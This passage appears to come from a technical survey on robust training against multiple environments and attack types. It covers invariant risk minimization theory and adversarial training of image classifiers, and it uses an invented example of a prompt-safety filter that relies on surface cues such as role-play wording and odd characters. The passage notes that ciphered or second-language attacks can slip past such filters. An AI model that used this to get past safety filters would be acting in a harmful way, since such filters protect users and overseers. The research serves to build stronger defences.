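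$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The averages $\mu_c$ and the variance $\sigma_c^2$ are the same in every environment, while $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e^2$ vary. The learner sees a fixed linear mixture of all the features and has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. There are $d_e$ misleading features.

A case with three misleading features and two environments can be worked by hand. In this invented example, a filter must separate hostile prompts from equally common harmless ones. It can measure odd characters, role-play wording and text in a second language. The table gives the average score of hostile prompts on each feature under two simulated adversaries. Harmless prompts have the same averages with the opposite sign.

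| Simulated adversary | Odd characters | Role-play | Second language | Variance of each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When a score averages $m$ for hostile prompts and $-m$ for harmless ones, with variance $v$, the best classifier multiplies it by $2m/v$. Odd characters should therefore have a weight of 2 under adversary 1 and 0 under adversary 2, while role-play should have a weight of 0 under adversary 1 and 2 under adversary 2. Neither feature is invariant, because its best weight changes with the adversary. Their sum still looks invariant, because its best weight is 1 under both adversary 1 ($m = 1$, $v = 2$) and adversary 2 ($m = 2$, $v = 4$).

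A filter that uses only this sum classifies 76% of prompts correctly under adversary 1 and 84% under adversary 2. Against an attacker who writes in a second language and leaves no other trace, the filter is right half the time. If odd characters become as typical of harmless prompts as they were of hostile ones under adversary 1, and role-play gives no information, its accuracy falls to 24%.

A score that combines the three features with coefficients $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ has a best weight of $2q_1/\lVert q\rVert^2$ under adversary 1 and $2q_2/\lVert q\rVert^2$ under adversary 2, where $\lVert q\rVert^2=q_1^2+q_2^2+q_3^2$. The combination passes if these weights are equal. This requires only that $q_1=q_2$, whatever $q_3$ is, so the two environments give one equation for three unknowns.

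Suppose the developer adds an adversary that uses only the second language, with an average of 1 and a variance of 1. This adds the equation $q_3=q_1$, but the plain sum of all three features still passes. A fourth adversary that raises odd characters and role-play by 1 each, again with variance 1, adds $q_1+q_2=q_1$. Together with the other equations, this leaves only the zero combination, so it took four environments to rule out three misleading features.

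The fourth adversary works only because it breaks the remaining cue. If it had instead raised each of the three features by one third, with the same variance, the best weight for their sum would have stayed at 2/3, as it was under the others. The developer would have trained against four different attacks and still had a filter that relies entirely on surface marks.

A developer who can control the harmless prompts has a quicker option in this example. After adversaries 1 and 2, the developer can add an environment in which hostile and harmless prompts have the same average on all three features. The best weight for any combination of features there is zero, so the sum of odd characters and role-play fails the test. The second-language score passes, but its weight is zero in all three environments, so the filter does not use it. The developer could approximate such an environment by rewriting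 harmless requests in the same way as the hostile ones, which could balance even marks that the developer has not noticed.

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove the general result. If there are no more environments than misleading features, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, a linear predictor can satisfy the IRM constraint while using $d_e+1-E$ independent combinations of misleading features. It also has a lower loss than the best predictor that uses only invariant features, so it scores better under IRM's objective. If there are more environments than misleading features, and the environments' averages and variances have no coincidental relationship, every useful linear predictor that satisfies the constraint uses only invariant features.

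With too few environments, some predictors satisfy the invariance constraint without using any invariant features. They also make fewer errors than the invariant predictor in every environment where the misleading signal is strong enough. A developer would not see the problem in either the training loss or the invariance penalty.

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the threshold on artificial data with three invariant and six misleading features. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy with the invariant features, and 99.8% with the misleading ones as long as their relation to the label held. The researchers then reversed that relation in the test data. With fewer than six training environments, IRM failed about as badly as ordinary training on the pooled data. It did far better with more than six, and occasionally found the invariant solution with exactly six. These results fit the theory well,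 but training was unstable, and IRM often collapsed to the ordinary solution unless the researchers tuned $\lambda$ and the learning rate carefully.

Arjovsky and colleagues were more optimistic that a few environments could be enough. Their theorem requires the number of environments to grow with the size of the representation, but they call this pessimistic and report that two environments are often sufficient in their experiments. One experiment used images of handwritten digits, coloured so that the colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test. The shape of the digit predicted the label 75% of the time. But colour is a single misleading feature, so the linear theory would also require only two environments.

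Rosenfeld and colleagues show that counting constraints can fail completely for nonlinear models such as neural networks. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and behaves like one from ordinary pooled training everywhere else. Its invariance penalty shrinks exponentially as the number of misleading features grows, so a developer could hardly tell it from a good solution. In a sufficiently distant environment where the misleading features point to the opposite answer, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The only general protection is training environments that roughly cover the possible ones, in which case ordinary training would also work. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that training tends to find it.

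### Methods that need fewer environments

With IRM and similar methods, the number of environments needed grows linearly with the number of misleading cues. Other methods need fewer because they use more of the information in each environment, but they make stronger assumptions about how environments differ.

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduced the number of environments needed to the order of $\log d_s$, where $d_s$ is the number of misleading features. Their method uses the covariance of features within each class, which measures how they vary together. It splits the environments into separate groups and uses one group per round. Each round keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances match across that group and discards the rest. A misleading combination may match by chance in one group, but it is unlikely to match again in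 a fresh group. Each round at least halves the number of misleading dimensions, so 1,024 of them would take about ten rounds. Each round needs a few environments of its own, and the theorem does not give an exact number.

The proof assumes linear mixing, bell-shaped distributions, unlimited data and a known number of invariant features. It also assumes that each environment disturbs the covariances of the misleading features in its own random way. Chen and colleagues prove that IRM and pooled training can still fail under these assumptions with as many as $d_s$ environments, so the improvement comes from the method rather than from the assumptions. The assumption of random disturbances is the doubtful one for attacks, because simulated adversaries built on the same template may have surface features that vary together in nearly the same way.

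Chen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data with 32 misleading features and between 3 and 15 environments. It had the highest test accuracy for a given number of environments. They could not apply it unchanged to neural networks, because its matching stage ignores the labels and would not find features that predict them. For neural networks, they used a related method that matches features while training the classifier. This method also needed far fewer environments than IRM or pooled training on noisy digit images.

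*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) finds invariant features more directly. Its first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one class in each environment. Only misleading features can change this average between environments, so the directions in which it stays constant must be invariant. The algorithm finds those directions and trains an ordinary classifier on them. It needs $d_s+1$ environments, because $E$ averages can reveal at most $E-1$ directions of change. IRM needs the same number, but ISR-Mean has no false solutions in which training can get stuck.

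The second algorithm, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments. It subtracts one environment's covariance from the other's. The invariant features have the same covariance in both, so it cancels out and leaves only the difference in the misleading features' covariance. In the prompt-filter example, the variance of each of the three misleading scores rises from 1 to 2, so the subtraction reveals all three, including the second language, which neither adversary used.

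This works because, under the model's assumptions, the variance of every misleading feature changes by the same amount. If the second-language score had kept a variance of 1 under both adversaries, the subtraction would have cancelled it as well, and the algorithm would have treated it as invariant. Chen and colleagues also describe a method that needs only a constant number of environments, but they call it extremely brittle because it depends so closely on the data model.

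*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) shows that the linear count depends partly on Rosenfeld and colleagues' assumption that the two classes have exactly opposite averages, which means the second class adds no new information. Without this symmetry, each class can reveal a different direction, and a problem with $k$ classes needs about $d_s/k+1$ environments. The table compares the requirements for 100 misleading features.

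| Method | Environments needed | With 100 misleading features | Main requirement beyond linear mixing and unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | more than $d_s$ | at least 101 | Averages and variances differ without coincidences |
| ISR-Mean, two classes | $d_s+1$ | 101 | No environment's average is a weighted mix of the others (weights summing to 1) |
| ISR, ten classes | $d_s/10+1$ | 11 | Each class and environment reveals new directions |
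| Iterative feature matching | order of $\log d_s$ | no exact figure | Covariances of misleading features vary randomly |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | 2 | Variance of all misleading features changes |

So ruling out the same 100 misleading features can take 101 environments or two. To use any of these numbers, a developer has to know both how many misleading features there are and how attacks change them.

### Finite data and distant environments

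All of these counts assume unlimited examples from each environment. Zheng's bound instead sets a minimum number of examples per environment, which falls as environments are added. With Zheng's illustrative constants and a target of 0.1 for the extra loss on the training environments, the bound requires about 275 examples per environment when there are ten environments, about 91 when there are 100, and at least 50 however many there are. The total still rises, from about 2,750 examples with ten environments to 9,100 with 100.

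The bound for new environments also includes a term for their distance from the training environments. More examples from the same environments cannot reduce this term, and adding training environments reduces it only if the added ones are closer to the new environments. Zheng plots an example in which the term is set to about 0.42 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, and the predicted loss never falls below that level. The paper includes no experiments, so these figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements of real attacks. Zheng also cites earlier theoretical work in which a few very different training domains are enough for good generalization, which suggests that fewer environments may be needed if they are varied.

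### What happened when researchers varied the number

Experimenters have measured how many environments a neural network needs in practice, which theorems about linear features can't show. They did this in settings where a computer can generate as many environments as they like.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with randomly generated levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, agents trained on few levels did much better on those levels than on new ones. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also improved scores on the training levels, probably because skills learned on some levels helped with others.

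In another experiment, the agents always played the levels in the same order and had to finish each one before reaching the next. They became competent at the first several levels, but when Cobbe and colleagues shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost no general skills. The agents had rarely got beyond the twentieth level, so however long they trained, they had practised on very few levels.

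Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for a standard test, because generalization begins near that number, and 200 for an easier version. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) used the same standard and still reported significant gaps for leading learning algorithms in all 16 games.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) found a sharper transition. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict numbers from examples in the prompt. Each task had a hidden rule, a list of eight coefficients, and a prompt contained up to 16 examples that followed it. A model could solve the training tasks either by memorizing their rules and working out which one fitted the prompt, or by learning to estimate any rule from the examples.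 Only the second approach works properly on new tasks.

The number of training tasks determined which approach the models moved towards. With up to about 64 tasks, they behaved as if they had memorized the rules. They improved on new tasks as the number rose, but the effect of training on more examples of the same tasks changed clearly between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, the extra examples pushed the models towards memorization and made them worse on new tasks, while above it they made the models better on new tasks.

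The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, reaching about 65,000 tasks for 32 coefficients. In the theory of Rosenfeld and colleagues, the number of environments needed also grows linearly with the number of dimensions, but it is only about one per misleading feature, while Raventós and colleagues needed about 2,000 tasks per coefficient. The two problems are too different for the ratio to mean much, but the gap is a reason not to use the theoretical count as a practical target.

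The threshold also depended on the model. A smaller transformer crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, presumably because it had less room to memorize. Weight decay, which keeps a model's weights small, also lowered the threshold but made performance worse. Smaller models don't always generalize better, though. In Procgen, larger networks did better on new levels after training on the same 500.

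Above the threshold, the transformers settled on a solution with higher training loss than memorizing the rules would have given. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse the predictor that minimizes the training objective, but real training may stop at a different one. Training could therefore need fewer environments than the theory suggests, or more if it reaches a misleading solution that the theory rules out.

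### Why pooled training is hard to beat

If ordinary training on pooled data absorbs misleading cues, methods designed to remove them should do better in unfamiliar environments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested this with DomainBed, a shared set of experiments for nine training methods on seven image datasets. The methods included IRM, one that gives more weight to environments with high loss, and several that match features between environments. The researchers held out each environment in turn, trained on the others and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

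Carefully implemented pooled training matched or beat the specialised methods. On PACS, a dataset of photographs and several kinds of artwork, its average accuracy was 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result. On Office-Home, the figures were 67.5% and 65.5%. Some of this advantage probably comes from a larger network, since most earlier studies of PACS used a smaller one. The comparison inside DomainBed is fairer because every method had the same network and the same number of attempts to find good settings.

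The linear theory offers one explanation, which is that PACS has too few environments. It has four, which leaves three for training, and photographs surely contain more than two misleading features. Rosenfeld and colleagues would expect IRM to do no better than pooled training with so few environments. On this reading, DomainBed shows that the specialised methods don't help when there are only a few environments, but not whether they would help with hundreds.

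A later paper, *Discovery of New Multi-Level Features for Domain Generalization via Knowledge Corruption* (2021), reports that the published code and random seeds do not reproduce the published results, because they select different training settings. This makes the exact figures less certain, but it doesn't show that another method would have performed best. Chen and colleagues cite further tests in which methods like IRM did not consistently beat pooled training, even on simple linear data.

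A more serious objection is that DomainBed reports average accuracy, which can hide improvements in the worst case. Wang and colleagues applied ISR-Cov to the features of a network that had been trained in the ordinary way to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Average accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.1%, but accuracy on the worst group, defined by a combination of hair colour and gender, rose from 46.4% to 79.7%. Judged by average accuracy alone, ISR-Cov would look like a step backwards despite this large improvement.

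This result is limited evidence about unseen attacks because all the groups appeared in the training data, although some were rare, and the researchers knew in advance which cue was misleading and used it to define the environments. On a dataset of birds in front of land or water, where the misleading cue was the background, applying ISR-Cov after ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 82.5%. Applying it after training that already focused on the worst group raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.0%. When a developer can name the cue, focusing training on the worst group may achieve most of the benefit.

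### Which results apply to attacks

The argument about false invariance applies most directly to a filter that uses a linear combination of features to separate hostile inputs from harmless ones. Each simulated adversary changes the superficial features, and the filter can combine them in a way that looks stable across all the training attacks. Unlike the percentages for random draws, this argument doesn't require future attacks to come from the same source as the training attacks. The invariant predictor works however the misleading features change, so it is a suitable goal when an attacker can choose the change.

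The theory of invariant prediction assumes that the invariant features stay intact, but an attacker may target those too. A hostile request written in a cipher hides its meaning as well as its style, and an altered image can damage the shapes that identify the object. If an attack leaves no feature invariant, adding training environments cannot produce an invariant predictor. The theory also assumes that each environment stays fixed, but an attack's surface cues may change whenever training teaches the model to ignore one.

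The theory fits tampering attacks less well, because it assumes the classifier stays in place and these attacks can undo it. A developer can still treat each simulated fine-tuning run as an environment, and researchers have applied invariance to unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a model. But the proofs about linear features do not show how many fine-tuning attacks a developer needs to simulate.

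The curves from Procgen and from Raventós and colleagues are only analogies for training against simulated adversaries. In each case, the levels or tasks came from a single generator, and nobody designed the new ones to defeat the trained model. The curves make it plausible that a handful of environments is too few and that longer training on a narrow set can do harm, but a result about 10,000 game levels does not mean that safety training needs 10,000 adversaries.

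One lesson from DomainBed applies to both kinds of attack. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, because a researcher who chooses them by looking at the test environment has used information that should be hidden. Their cross-validation rule is to leave out each training environment in turn, pick the settings that do best on the omitted ones, and then retrain on all the training environments. A developer with six simulated adversaries could do the same, but would need six extra training runs for every group of settings.

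## Image classifiers trained on several kinds of perturbation

Image classifiers provide the longest record of what happens when developers train against more kinds of attack, although most experiments use only two to four. These experiments still test the theory's assumption that one model can withstand all the simulated attacks, and they measure how well such a model withstands attacks left out of training.

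### Types of perturbation

An attack on an image needs a limit, since an attacker who could change the image freely would always succeed. A perturbation type is a kind of change together with a way of measuring its size. The most common type, written $L_\infty$, limits the largest change to any single colour value, so the attacker can alter every pixel slightly. The $L_1$ type limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels drastically.

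Tramèr and Boneh used both types on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. Their $L_\infty$ attacker could change every value by up to 4 steps, or 12,288 steps in total. Their $L_1$ attacker was limited to 2,000 steps in total but could change a single value by up to 255, so each attacker could make changes that the other could not.

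Other common types include small rotations and shifts, slight warping, recolouring, and $L_2$, which limits the straight-line distance between the two images. Each type is roughly an attack family, and the size limit is one of its settings.

### Robustness to one type can exclude another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some pairs of perturbation types, no single model can withstand both. In their example, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

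$$x_0 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases} \qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d \sim \mathcal N(y\eta,\,1)$$

Because $\eta$ is small, a single weak feature predicts the label almost no better than chance, but the sum of all of them can predict it well. For example, with 10,000 weak features and an $\eta$ of 0.02, the sum averages 200 for one class and −200 for the other, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

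An $L_\infty$ attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 moves this sum by 400, enough to make nearly all of those answers wrong, but cannot reverse the strong feature. An $L_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can reverse the strong feature by moving it from $+1$ to $-1$, but can move the sum by at most 2. A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the first attacker and fails against the second, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite.

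Combining the features does not help. The $L_\infty$ attacker can shift the weak features of an input from class $+1$, and the $L_1$ attacker can reverse the strong feature of an input from class $-1$. In both cases the strong feature is then $+1$ with probability $p_0$ and the weak features average $-\eta$, so a classifier cannot tell the two inputs apart, and any answer it gives is wrong for one of them. The average error rate over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always giving the same answer. Tramèr and Boneh call such perturbations mutually exclusive, and they prove that $L_\infty$ changes and small rotations and shifts are nearly exclusive in a similar example.

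### The accuracy lost on real images

The conflict is milder on real images. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh's specialist models, each trained on one type of perturbation, classified 71.0% of images correctly under $L_\infty$ attack and 66.2% under $L_1$ attack. A single model that matched both specialists could therefore classify at most 66.2% of images correctly under whichever attack was worse for each image. Training on the worst attack for each image reached 61.1% on this measure, and training on the average of the two attacks reached 59.4%. The $L_\infty$ specialist reached only 16.4%, so a developer who expects both attacks gains a great deal from training on both. Across their experiments, models trained to resist several types were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the specialists.

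The two models trained on both types had 100% accuracy on the training data, so their errors came from failing to generalize to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that these models may have memorized more because they could not learn features that resist both attacks.

Their worst result came from MNIST, a much simpler dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a model against $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks that follow the gradient of the loss. It seemed to resist all three, but attacks that do not use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. The model had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold. Most pixels in these images are black, so small changes to them had no effect on the output, and the $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks had no gradient to follow. These two simulated adversaries therefore stopped finding failures, even though larger changes still fooled the model.

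Attacks that mixed two types of perturbation lowered accuracy further, even for models trained on both types. Mixing $L_\infty$ changes with rotations and shifts lowered it from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing $L_\infty$ and $L_1$ changes had a smaller effect, lowering accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### The cost of each added type

Average and worst-case training both run every attack on every image, so the compute needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to the number of attack types. Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, proposed stochastic adversarial training, which needs less compute because it picks one attack type at random for each batch of images. They reasoned that training has to cover the range of attacks but need not use all of them at once. The table gives their results for $L_1$,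 $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Hours | Average accuracy over the three types | Accuracy under the worst type for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ only | 4.5 | 41.9% | 25.6% |
| Average of three types | 16.9 | 53.7% | 34.1% |
| Worst of three types | 16.3 | 54.1% | 39.7% |
| One random type per batch | 5.5 | 54.6% | 35.0% |
| One random type per batch, with two additions | 8.4 | 57.2% | 41.4% |

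Random sampling took a third as long as average training and performed about as well. It did worse than worst-case training on the worst-case measure, which makes sense because sampling perturbation types uniformly is a way to minimize the average with less computation. The two additions in the last row are a penalty for giving different answers to different versions of an image, and a second network that learns what noise to add to the training images. With both additions, the method outperformed worst-case training and took about half as long.

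The saving has a limit because adding types leaves fewer batches for each. With three types, each gets a third of the batches, but with thirty, each would get one in thirty. Madaan and colleagues do not test enough types to show how many a model can learn to resist on that schedule.

Training on several types of perturbation can also be unstable. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, found that test accuracy fluctuated from one pass through the data to the next. They trace part of this instability to the shape of the loss. In a simple linear model, the loss bends sharply in different places for different types, and the combined loss has all of these bends. To reduce the instability, they give each type its own step size, which is smaller for types whose loss is less smooth.

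### Transfer between types

Training on one type of perturbation protects a model unevenly against the others, which limits how much of this burden developers can avoid. In an example Xiao and colleagues give for CIFAR-10, an $L_\infty$-trained model classified 53.9% of images correctly under $L_2$ attack, not far below the $L_2$ specialist's 61.7%. Under $L_1$ attack its accuracy was 17.2%, compared with 89.8% for the $L_1$ specialist. The $L_1$ specialist's accuracy was 0% against both other types. Madaan and colleagues also recorded 0% for their $L_1$ specialist, but Tramèr and Boneh's reached 53.4% against $L_\infty$ changes half as large as those Madaan and colleagues used. Transfer between the same two types can evidently vary widely with the sizes allowed, and perhaps with how each team ran its training attack.

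In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used images from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They applied five types of change: $L_\infty$, $L_2$, $L_1$, elastic warping, and changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores. They used six or seven sizes of each type, for a total of 32 attacks, and tested models trained on each attack against all 32.

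In the resulting grid, training on large elastic changes made models more resistant to large elastic changes and less resistant to every other type. Training on $L_2$ transferred better. It gave slightly lower accuracy than $L_\infty$ training against $L_\infty$ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else, at every size for which $L_\infty$ training was useful. A developer who could train on only one of these two types would do better to choose $L_2$, even though $L_\infty$ was more common at the time.

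### A second type and six held-out attacks

Kang and colleagues held out six attacks for testing in ImageNet-UA, their benchmark of unforeseen attacks: $L_1$, elastic, JPEG, and three that add artificial fog, snow or a patterned noise. An optimizer shapes the fog or snow to fool the classifier, which makes it much more damaging than ordinary simulated weather. A model's score on an attack is its accuracy over six attack sizes, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training directly on that attack. The last column of the table averages this score over the six held-out attacks.

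| Training attack and maximum size | Accuracy without attack | $L_\infty$ score | $L_2$ score | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| $L_\infty$, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| $L_\infty$, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| $L_2$, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| $L_\infty$, 8, and $L_2$, 2,400 | 76.5% | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |
| $L_\infty$, 16, and $L_2$, 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

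Adding $L_\infty$ to $L_2$ training doubled the computation required and raised the best held-out score from 50.7 to 50.9. The $L_2$ model already scored 79.6 against $L_\infty$ attacks, so training on them as well could add little. There was still much room for improvement, since models trained directly on one of the held-out attacks scored above 80 on it.

Changing the perturbation strength had a larger effect than adding a second type, but the effect was not always good. Increasing the maximum $L_\infty$ change from 4 to 32 raised the $L_\infty$ score by 16 points but lowered the held-out score by more than 10. A developer who tested only against $L_\infty$ attacks would have seen steady progress. This qualifies the idea that a stronger adversary can partly replace more adversaries, because an adversary can be strengthened either by searching harder within a fixed limit or by allowing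 larger changes, and larger changes can make the model specialize.

Classifiers can gain some protection without a simulated adversary. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, raised a standard network's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its accuracy on unaltered images. That is far less than $L_2$ training achieved, but adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

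Later benchmarks test more combinations. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) covers nine attack types at 20 strengths and ranks defences separately for their average and worst-case performance.

### When the average hides the hardest attack

Training on more attacks can even make a model worse at resisting the ones it trains on. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues, 2022) treated each attack as a domain, as in domain generalization theory, and compared two models on CIFAR-10. One was trained on a single $L_\infty$ attack. The other was trained by averaging over unaltered images and three attacks: the same $L_\infty$ attack, a second $L_\infty$ attack and an $L_2$ attack. The model trained on three attacks did worse against all three. Its accuracy under the shared $L_\infty$ attack was 34.4%, compared with 47.3% for the single-attack model.

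The model trained on three attacks also did worse against new families of attack than the model trained on one. Its accuracy was 24.5% under recolouring, compared with 50.5% for the other model, and 4.0% under warping, compared with 12.1%. A likely reason is that only a quarter of its training examples came from the most useful attack, and the average let good results on easier examples make up for bad results on harder ones.

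Ibrahim and colleagues then added a penalty for uneven performance, a method known as risk extrapolation. With $\ell_i(\theta)$ as the model's loss under attack $i$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big(\ell_i(\theta)\big)$$

where the variance measures how much the loss differs between attacks and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. With the same three attacks and the penalty, accuracy rose to 63.5% under recolouring and 31.8% under warping, well above the single-attack model. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 80.0% to 76.8%. Against a set of attacks that no model had trained on, including stronger versions of both $L_\infty$ attacks, the penalized model only roughly matched the single-attack model, with 27.9% and 28.9%.

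Earlier results on DomainBed gave little reason to expect this improvement, because specialised methods rarely beat pooled training there. The penalty may work better on attacks than on artwork and photographs because some attacks are much harder than others.

The choice of attacks mattered too. On MNIST, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two models with the penalty, each on unaltered images and three attacks. The first model trained on the three attacks from the CIFAR-10 experiment, and the second on gradient attacks of the $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ types. Against a set of attacks that neither had seen, the first model's accuracy was 34.6% and the second's was 8.1%. Both had trained on the same number of attacks, but the first model's attacks covered the held-out set better because that set included stronger versions of two of them.

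### Penalizing sensitivity to the known attack

A developer can also try to get more from a single type. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, define an unforeseen adversary as one that can make every change in the training attack's set $S$ and others besides. Call this larger set $T$. Their theory depends on how much the model's internal features $h$ can change within a set $N$ of allowed changes, which they call variation:

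$$V(h,N)=\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

If small changes in the features cause only small changes in the loss, the extra loss under the unforeseen attack is limited by the variation over $T$:

$$L_T-L_S\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The constants $\rho$ and $\sigma$ measure how sharply the loss responds to the model's output and how sharply the output responds to the features. The developer cannot compute $V(h,T)$ without knowing the attack, so the argument works only if a model with low variation over $S$ also has low variation over $T$. Dai and colleagues prove this for linear features and $L_p$ attacks ($L_1$, $L_2$ and so on), provided the features do not respond far more strongly in some directions than in others. They also measured hundreds of saved neural networks and found a similar pattern for $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks. But they have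 no proof for neural networks, and they acknowledge that the bound can be loose.

Their method adds the variation over the training attack to the loss as a penalty. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that an $L_\infty$-trained model classified correctly under every test attack rose from 2.5% to 12.6%. The attacks included larger $L_\infty$ changes, $L_2$ changes, warping and recolouring. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 82.8% to 72.9%. For an $L_2$-trained model, accuracy against the combination of $L_2$ changes and warping rose from 0.8% to 34.4%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by only about 3 percentage points.

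### When another type helps, does nothing or hurts

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of adding perturbation types one at a time. In its scenario, a developer has already deployed a model when researchers publish a new attack. Retraining from scratch is slow, so the developer fine-tunes the existing model. The table shows one CIFAR-10 model as it trains on $L_2$ attacks and then on three further types, using the worst known attack for each image. An asterisk marks a type the model has not yet trained on.

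| Types in training so far | $L_2$ | Warping | $L_\infty$ | Recolouring | Worst of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 69.7% | 2.1%* | 28.4%* | 44.9%* | 1.2% |
| $L_2$, warping | 57.1% | 58.7% | 12.5%* | 49.0%* | 12.4% |
| $L_2$, warping, $L_\infty$ | 65.6% | 56.7% | 36.9% | 65.7%* | 34.8% |
| $L_2$, warping, $L_\infty$, recolouring | 66.2% | 57.5% | 37.8% | 69.3% | 36.0% |

Each added type of perturbation had a different effect. Training on warping fixed a near-total weakness to warping but cut accuracy under the unseen $L_\infty$ attack by more than half. Adding $L_\infty$ then raised accuracy under recolouring, which was still unseen, by almost 17 points and recovered most of the accuracy lost against $L_2$. The model already resisted recolouring fairly well before training on it, so adding this fourth type had little effect. The experiment changes the order and amount of training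 along with the number of types, so it can't isolate the effect of number. It does show that training on more types can come with either better or worse resistance to an unseen attack.

A model can also lose its resistance to attack types it trained on earlier. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the newest attack alone, its accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after training on $L_\infty$ attacks, and to 3.9% after training on recolouring.

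To reduce this forgetting, they penalize the largest distance between the model's outputs on an original image and an attacked version of it. They prove that, apart from a sampling error, the difference in loss between two attacks is at most proportional to the sum of the two attacks' distances. Training can directly reduce the distance only for attacks it simulates, so protection against an unseen attack again depends on its distance falling along with theirs.

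They often did. With the penalty, a model trained only on $L_2$ perturbations correctly classified 31.3% of images under the worst of the four types, not far below the 36.0% for a model trained on all four without the penalty. Results were less encouraging in a broader test with 12 attack types and a weaker version of the penalty. Average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 48.9%, but only 5.9% of images were classified correctly under all 12 attacks.

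The penalty made fine-tuning competitive on CIFAR-10. Training from scratch on the worst of the four types took 61 hours and gave a worst-case accuracy of 37.4%. Starting with one type and fine-tuning with the penalty while adding the others took 27 hours and reached 34.9%. Training from scratch with one random type per batch took 13 hours and reached 30.8%. But on two other datasets, training from scratch outperformed fine-tuning, and Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general.

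Adding a perturbation type to training most reliably improves robustness to that same type, when the model is still weak against it. Madaan and colleagues found this for rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10. Their full method gave 52.4% accuracy under this attack when training left it out and 68.9% when training included it, while accuracy against the other types was similar in both cases. Training took less time with the extra type, presumably because that attack needed less computation than the others it sometimes replaced.

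Adding a new perturbation type mostly wastes computing time if the model already resists it, as with $L_\infty$ after $L_2$ in ImageNet-UA. It can do harm if resisting the new type requires features that another attack exploits, which plausibly explains the effect of warping on $L_\infty$ accuracy. It can also do harm if training on the average objective improves resistance to easier attacks at the expense of a harder one.

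A developer can't predict which of these will happen from the type of perturbation alone. Adding $L_\infty$ did almost nothing for Kang and colleagues' $L_2$-trained model, but it was the most useful addition in the 2025 sequence, where the model had just lost much of its resistance to $L_\infty$. A developer can check by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the candidate type and testing it on several types kept out of training. In the 2025 experiment, each such step took between 4 and 8.5 hours.

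## Language models trained on several families of jailbreak and prompt injection

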